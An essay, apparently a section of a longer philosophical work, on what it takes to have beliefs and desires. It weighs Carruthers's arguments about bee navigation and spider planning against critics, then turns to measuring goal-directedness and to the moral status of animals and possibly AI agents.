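Dennett is also known for a very undemanding view of what it takes to have beliefs. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. We can do this even with a thermostat, by saying it wants the room to be above 70 °F and believes the room has become colder. As Carruthers explains the view, there is no further fact about whether this is correct. It is just more or less useful, depending on how easily we can explain the behaviour in other ways.

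Carruthers objects that Dennett's view makes it almost trivial that animals have minds. Dennett's defenders can reply that explaining a system by beliefs and desires adds nothing for a thermostat, whose wiring is easy to follow, but is indispensable for a chess opponent. But then whether a system has beliefs depends partly on the observer, since a child who knows nothing about wiring may find it very useful to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. On Dennett's view, a failed test shows that explaining the system by beliefs and desires has stopped working well, not that the system lacks some inner part that people have.

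Carruthers thinks inner structure matters and requires a belief-desire architecture, in which separate states represent how things are and what is wanted, and combine through their contents to select an action. These states must also have parts, and changing a part must be able to change the decision. For example, if I want my plants to get water and believe it will rain here today, I may stay indoors, but if I believe it will rain here next week instead, I will probably go out and water them.

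A series of inherited steps does not meet this requirement, even if the animal's senses guide each step. Yet Carruthers argued in 2004 and again in 2007 that honeybees do meet it when they navigate. Suppose a bee has learned that there is nectar 200 metres from the hive, 30° west of the sun. If it is at the hive and wants nectar, it flies in that direction. If it is at the flowers and wants to go home, it can use the same information by turning the direction round:

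30° + 180° = 210° west of the sun

Bees therefore use one piece of information for two goals. Carruthers thinks it very unlikely that they instead have a separate built-in system for each task, because each system would have to repeat the same demanding calculations.

Randolf Menzel and colleagues gave bees a more difficult problem by catching them as they were about to fly from the hive to a feeder, releasing them somewhere else, and tracking them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder. They then flew in loops, as though searching, and finally went straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive. Someone who watched only the first part of the flight would have recorded a rigid routine that failed.

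Carruthers takes the direct flights as evidence of a map. A bee might manage with less, if it recognised a landmark and remembered the way home from there. If **h** is the route from the landmark to the hive and **f** is the route from the hive to the feeder, the direct route from the landmark to the feeder is

**h** + **f**

A bee would not need a complete map to add these, but it would still be combining two pieces of information to reach a place it wanted, which is much of what Carruthers is looking for.

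Carruthers also credits jumping spiders with simple planning. In one experiment, spiders on a tower could see prey and two routes to it, but had to climb down before starting on either. They chose the routes equally often when both were complete, but strongly preferred the complete one when the other had a gap. Before climbing down, they had traced the routes with their eyes, starting from the prey, and looked back at the prey when they came to a gap.

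The spiders did not need to try the broken route first, so they were not choosing by physical trial and error. But a simpler rule might produce the same choice. Suppose a spider looks along any unbroken line leading from the prey, starts again when the line stops, and then walks to wherever its gaze ended up. It would usually choose the complete route without comparing two plans. To test this, researchers could add an unbroken line that spiders can see but have learned they can't walk on.

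### What critics say about the bee's mind

Jonathan Bennett had already used honeybees to explore what reason requires in *Rationality* (1964). He denied that they are fully rational, although their dances direct other bees to food. He thought that full rationality requires judgements about the past and about what is true in general, and that a creature needs language to express them.

Carruthers disagrees with philosophers who think that having a mind requires language or responsiveness to reasons, partly because this would exclude human infants. Bennett could agree with Carruthers, because he was asking what makes a creature rational, and a creature might have simple beliefs without being able to judge whether they are well founded. Carruthers would then be describing the fourth grade of adjustment and Bennett the fifth.

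Some evidence suggests that bees use information about the past. When a source of nectar runs out late in the day, most of the bees that fed there wait in the hive the next morning while a few go to check the source. The waiting bees ignore dances for other places but set out again when a dance indicates the old one. Carruthers concludes that they remember that nectar was there and then come to believe that it is there now. Bennett would probably want more evidence, since a stored location that a matching dance can reactivate would also explain the behaviour, and a bee with only that could not use the past as a reason to doubt anything.

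Calvo Garzón (2008), in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems*, argues that if Carruthers's reasoning shows that bees have minds, it shows that plants do too. If the test is how complex the processing is between sensing and responding, plants may pass it. Carruthers could reply that complexity is not enough, and that a plant would have to use the same stored information for different goals, as a bee does when it flies out and when it flies home.

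Calvo Garzón also questions why beliefs must be separate states with separate parts. In many artificial neural networks, each connection helps to store everything the network has learned, so no single piece of the network is the belief that it will rain. Carruthers doubted that such networks could explain structured thought. But in 1998 Jeffrey Elman reported on a network whose training data used "boy" only as the subject of a sentence. The network still predicted that "boy" could come after "the girl talks to", because it had learned that "boy" behaves like other words for people.

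Language models are also neural networks, and they combine words in new ways far better than Elman's did. They show that a system does not need hand-built symbols to do this. It is harder to say whether they count against Carruthers, because training might have produced something like separate, structured states inside them.

Webb questions how much an insect needs to represent. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards his song. Her ears are on her front legs, connected by a tube whose length makes her best at detecting the direction of sounds at the pitch of her own species' song. Steering towards a sound therefore partly picks out the right song, which would otherwise seem to require a separate step of recognition. A robot built on these principles did not obviously need any inner representation of a male.

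Webb concludes that building an accurate inner picture of the world rarely helps an animal control its actions, but her robot also provides evidence against this. When the researchers gave it a reflex that corrects unintended turns, it could no longer steer properly. Each time it turned left towards the song, its view swept to the right and the reflex turned it back. The robot needed to predict how its own turn would change its view and cancel that part of the signal. Fruit flies have nerve cells that receive this kind of cancelling signal when the fly tries to turn.

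Cheng (2022), in *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, describes navigation as a form of negative feedback. This could explain much of what a bee does once it has a destination, but not why it switches from heading for nectar to heading for the hive. That switch is Carruthers's best evidence, and his critics need to explain it with something simpler than a desire.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

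Most of these arguments assume that a system either has a goal or does not. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure this objectively. One measure they criticise is how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is trying to maximise something. By this measure, a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that it makes the choices that would best get it to the cheese.

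Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in no matter where it goes. A mouse that wandered at random would reach the hole as surely as one determined to get there, so the mouse's behaviour could not show whether it had that goal. Even with ordinary cheese, it is hard to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that would stop it feeling hungry. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for something else, but finer distinctions will always remain.

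Looking inside the system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal produces no recognisable pattern in them.

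This experiment shows less than the paper suggests. Someone could probably tell which task each network had learned by giving it examples from both tasks and looking at its answers. The information must therefore be in the network, even though these programs could not find it in the raw numbers.

The conclusion about objectivity is also open to question. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose, everyone gets the same answer. Perhaps people can likewise measure goals objectively once they agree on a list of possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that physicists know how to convert one speed into the other, but nobody knows how to convert between lists of goals.

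Even the boundary of the system is partly up to the observer. Samengo illustrates this with a thought experiment about gas in a box with two chambers. A demon opens a tiny door between them only for molecules moving from right to left, so the gas ends up in the left chamber wherever its molecules began. The gas seems to be trying to get there if we consider it alone, but not if we include the demon and its memory of where each molecule was.

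Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals can be useful if people state their assumptions. They would rather study how AI agents behave together in realistic simulations, but acknowledge that people may later use the agents in ways the simulations didn't cover. Their argument is a good reason to report narrow results, such as "The agent ran past the coin when we moved it", which remain true whatever one thinks a goal is.

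### Moral status and consciousness

These disputes could affect how people ought to treat animals and machines. Carruthers argues that pain matters morally because the creature wants it to stop. Some people on morphine say that their pain feels the same but they no longer mind it, and he thinks they no longer need our sympathy for it. If he is right, a creature matters in this way only if it has desires that can go unmet. An animal that merely ran through routines would have no such desires, but a bee might.

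This leads to what Carruthers calls a challenge for ethical theory. He thinks it is impossible to hold all four of these beliefs together:

1. When people suffer, the basic reason for sympathy is that their desires are frustrated.
2. Some insects and spiders also have desires that can be frustrated.
3. Their suffering makes no direct moral claim on us.
4. The suffering of dogs, cats, horses and apes does make such a claim.

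Carruthers gives up the fourth belief, or keeps only a very weak version of it, and considers it absurd to give up the third. But he says that most people probably don't think insects have minds at all. If that is why they feel free to ignore insects, their confidence is poor evidence of what they would think if they accepted his argument for the second belief.

Carruthers could reply that having desires makes sympathy possible without making it a duty. He prefers a moral theory based on rules that rational agents could agree to, which would leave bees out. Such a theory needs a further argument to protect human infants, who can't agree to rules either. Carruthers thinks a stable society has to give all human beings the same basic standing, but this makes an infant's protection depend on what keeps society stable.

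Another response is that a frustrated desire matters only if having it feels like something. Philosophers call this kind of feeling phenomenal consciousness, and tests of flexibility don't measure it. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual part of the brain, can often point to objects they say they can't see, so they seem to act on sight without being conscious of it. A patient who wakes during surgery while paralysed by a drug may be conscious and in great pain but unable to do anything about it.

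Allen-Hermanson (2008) asks in the subtitle of *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* whether bees are "natural zombies". In philosophy, zombies are imaginary beings that behave like conscious ones but have no experience. The question remains open even if Carruthers is right about the bee's beliefs and desires. American Scientist's *Expanding Consciousness* reports that until recently scientists thought of social insects as close to zombies, because they took the insects for reflex machines. But neither rigid nor flexible behaviour settles whether an animal has feelings. A person with hiccups, for example, can't stop them but still feels them.

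Recent writers on AI welfare similarly separate agency from consciousness. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat consciousness and "robust agency" as two possible grounds for giving an AI system moral consideration. Robust agency includes pursuing goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding forms involve reflecting on these or assessing them rationally. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents built from language models may already have beliefs and desires, and so may have lives that can go well or badly.

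If agency is one of the grounds, changed-conditions tests are morally relevant. Passing the test with the red and blue tokens would be some evidence that an animal or machine has agency, but no evidence that it minds getting the wrong tokens. Carruthers's argument about morphine depends on minding, so anyone who applies it to machines needs evidence that they mind, in addition to evidence that they choose successfully.

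A failure would be just as hard to interpret. A language-model agent may repeat its mistakes when the surrounding software deletes its notes, but adjust when the software keeps them. If moral status depends on agency, we have to decide whether the agency belongs to the model alone or to the model together with its notes. Samengo's point about boundaries would then affect what deserves moral consideration, as well as how to describe it.
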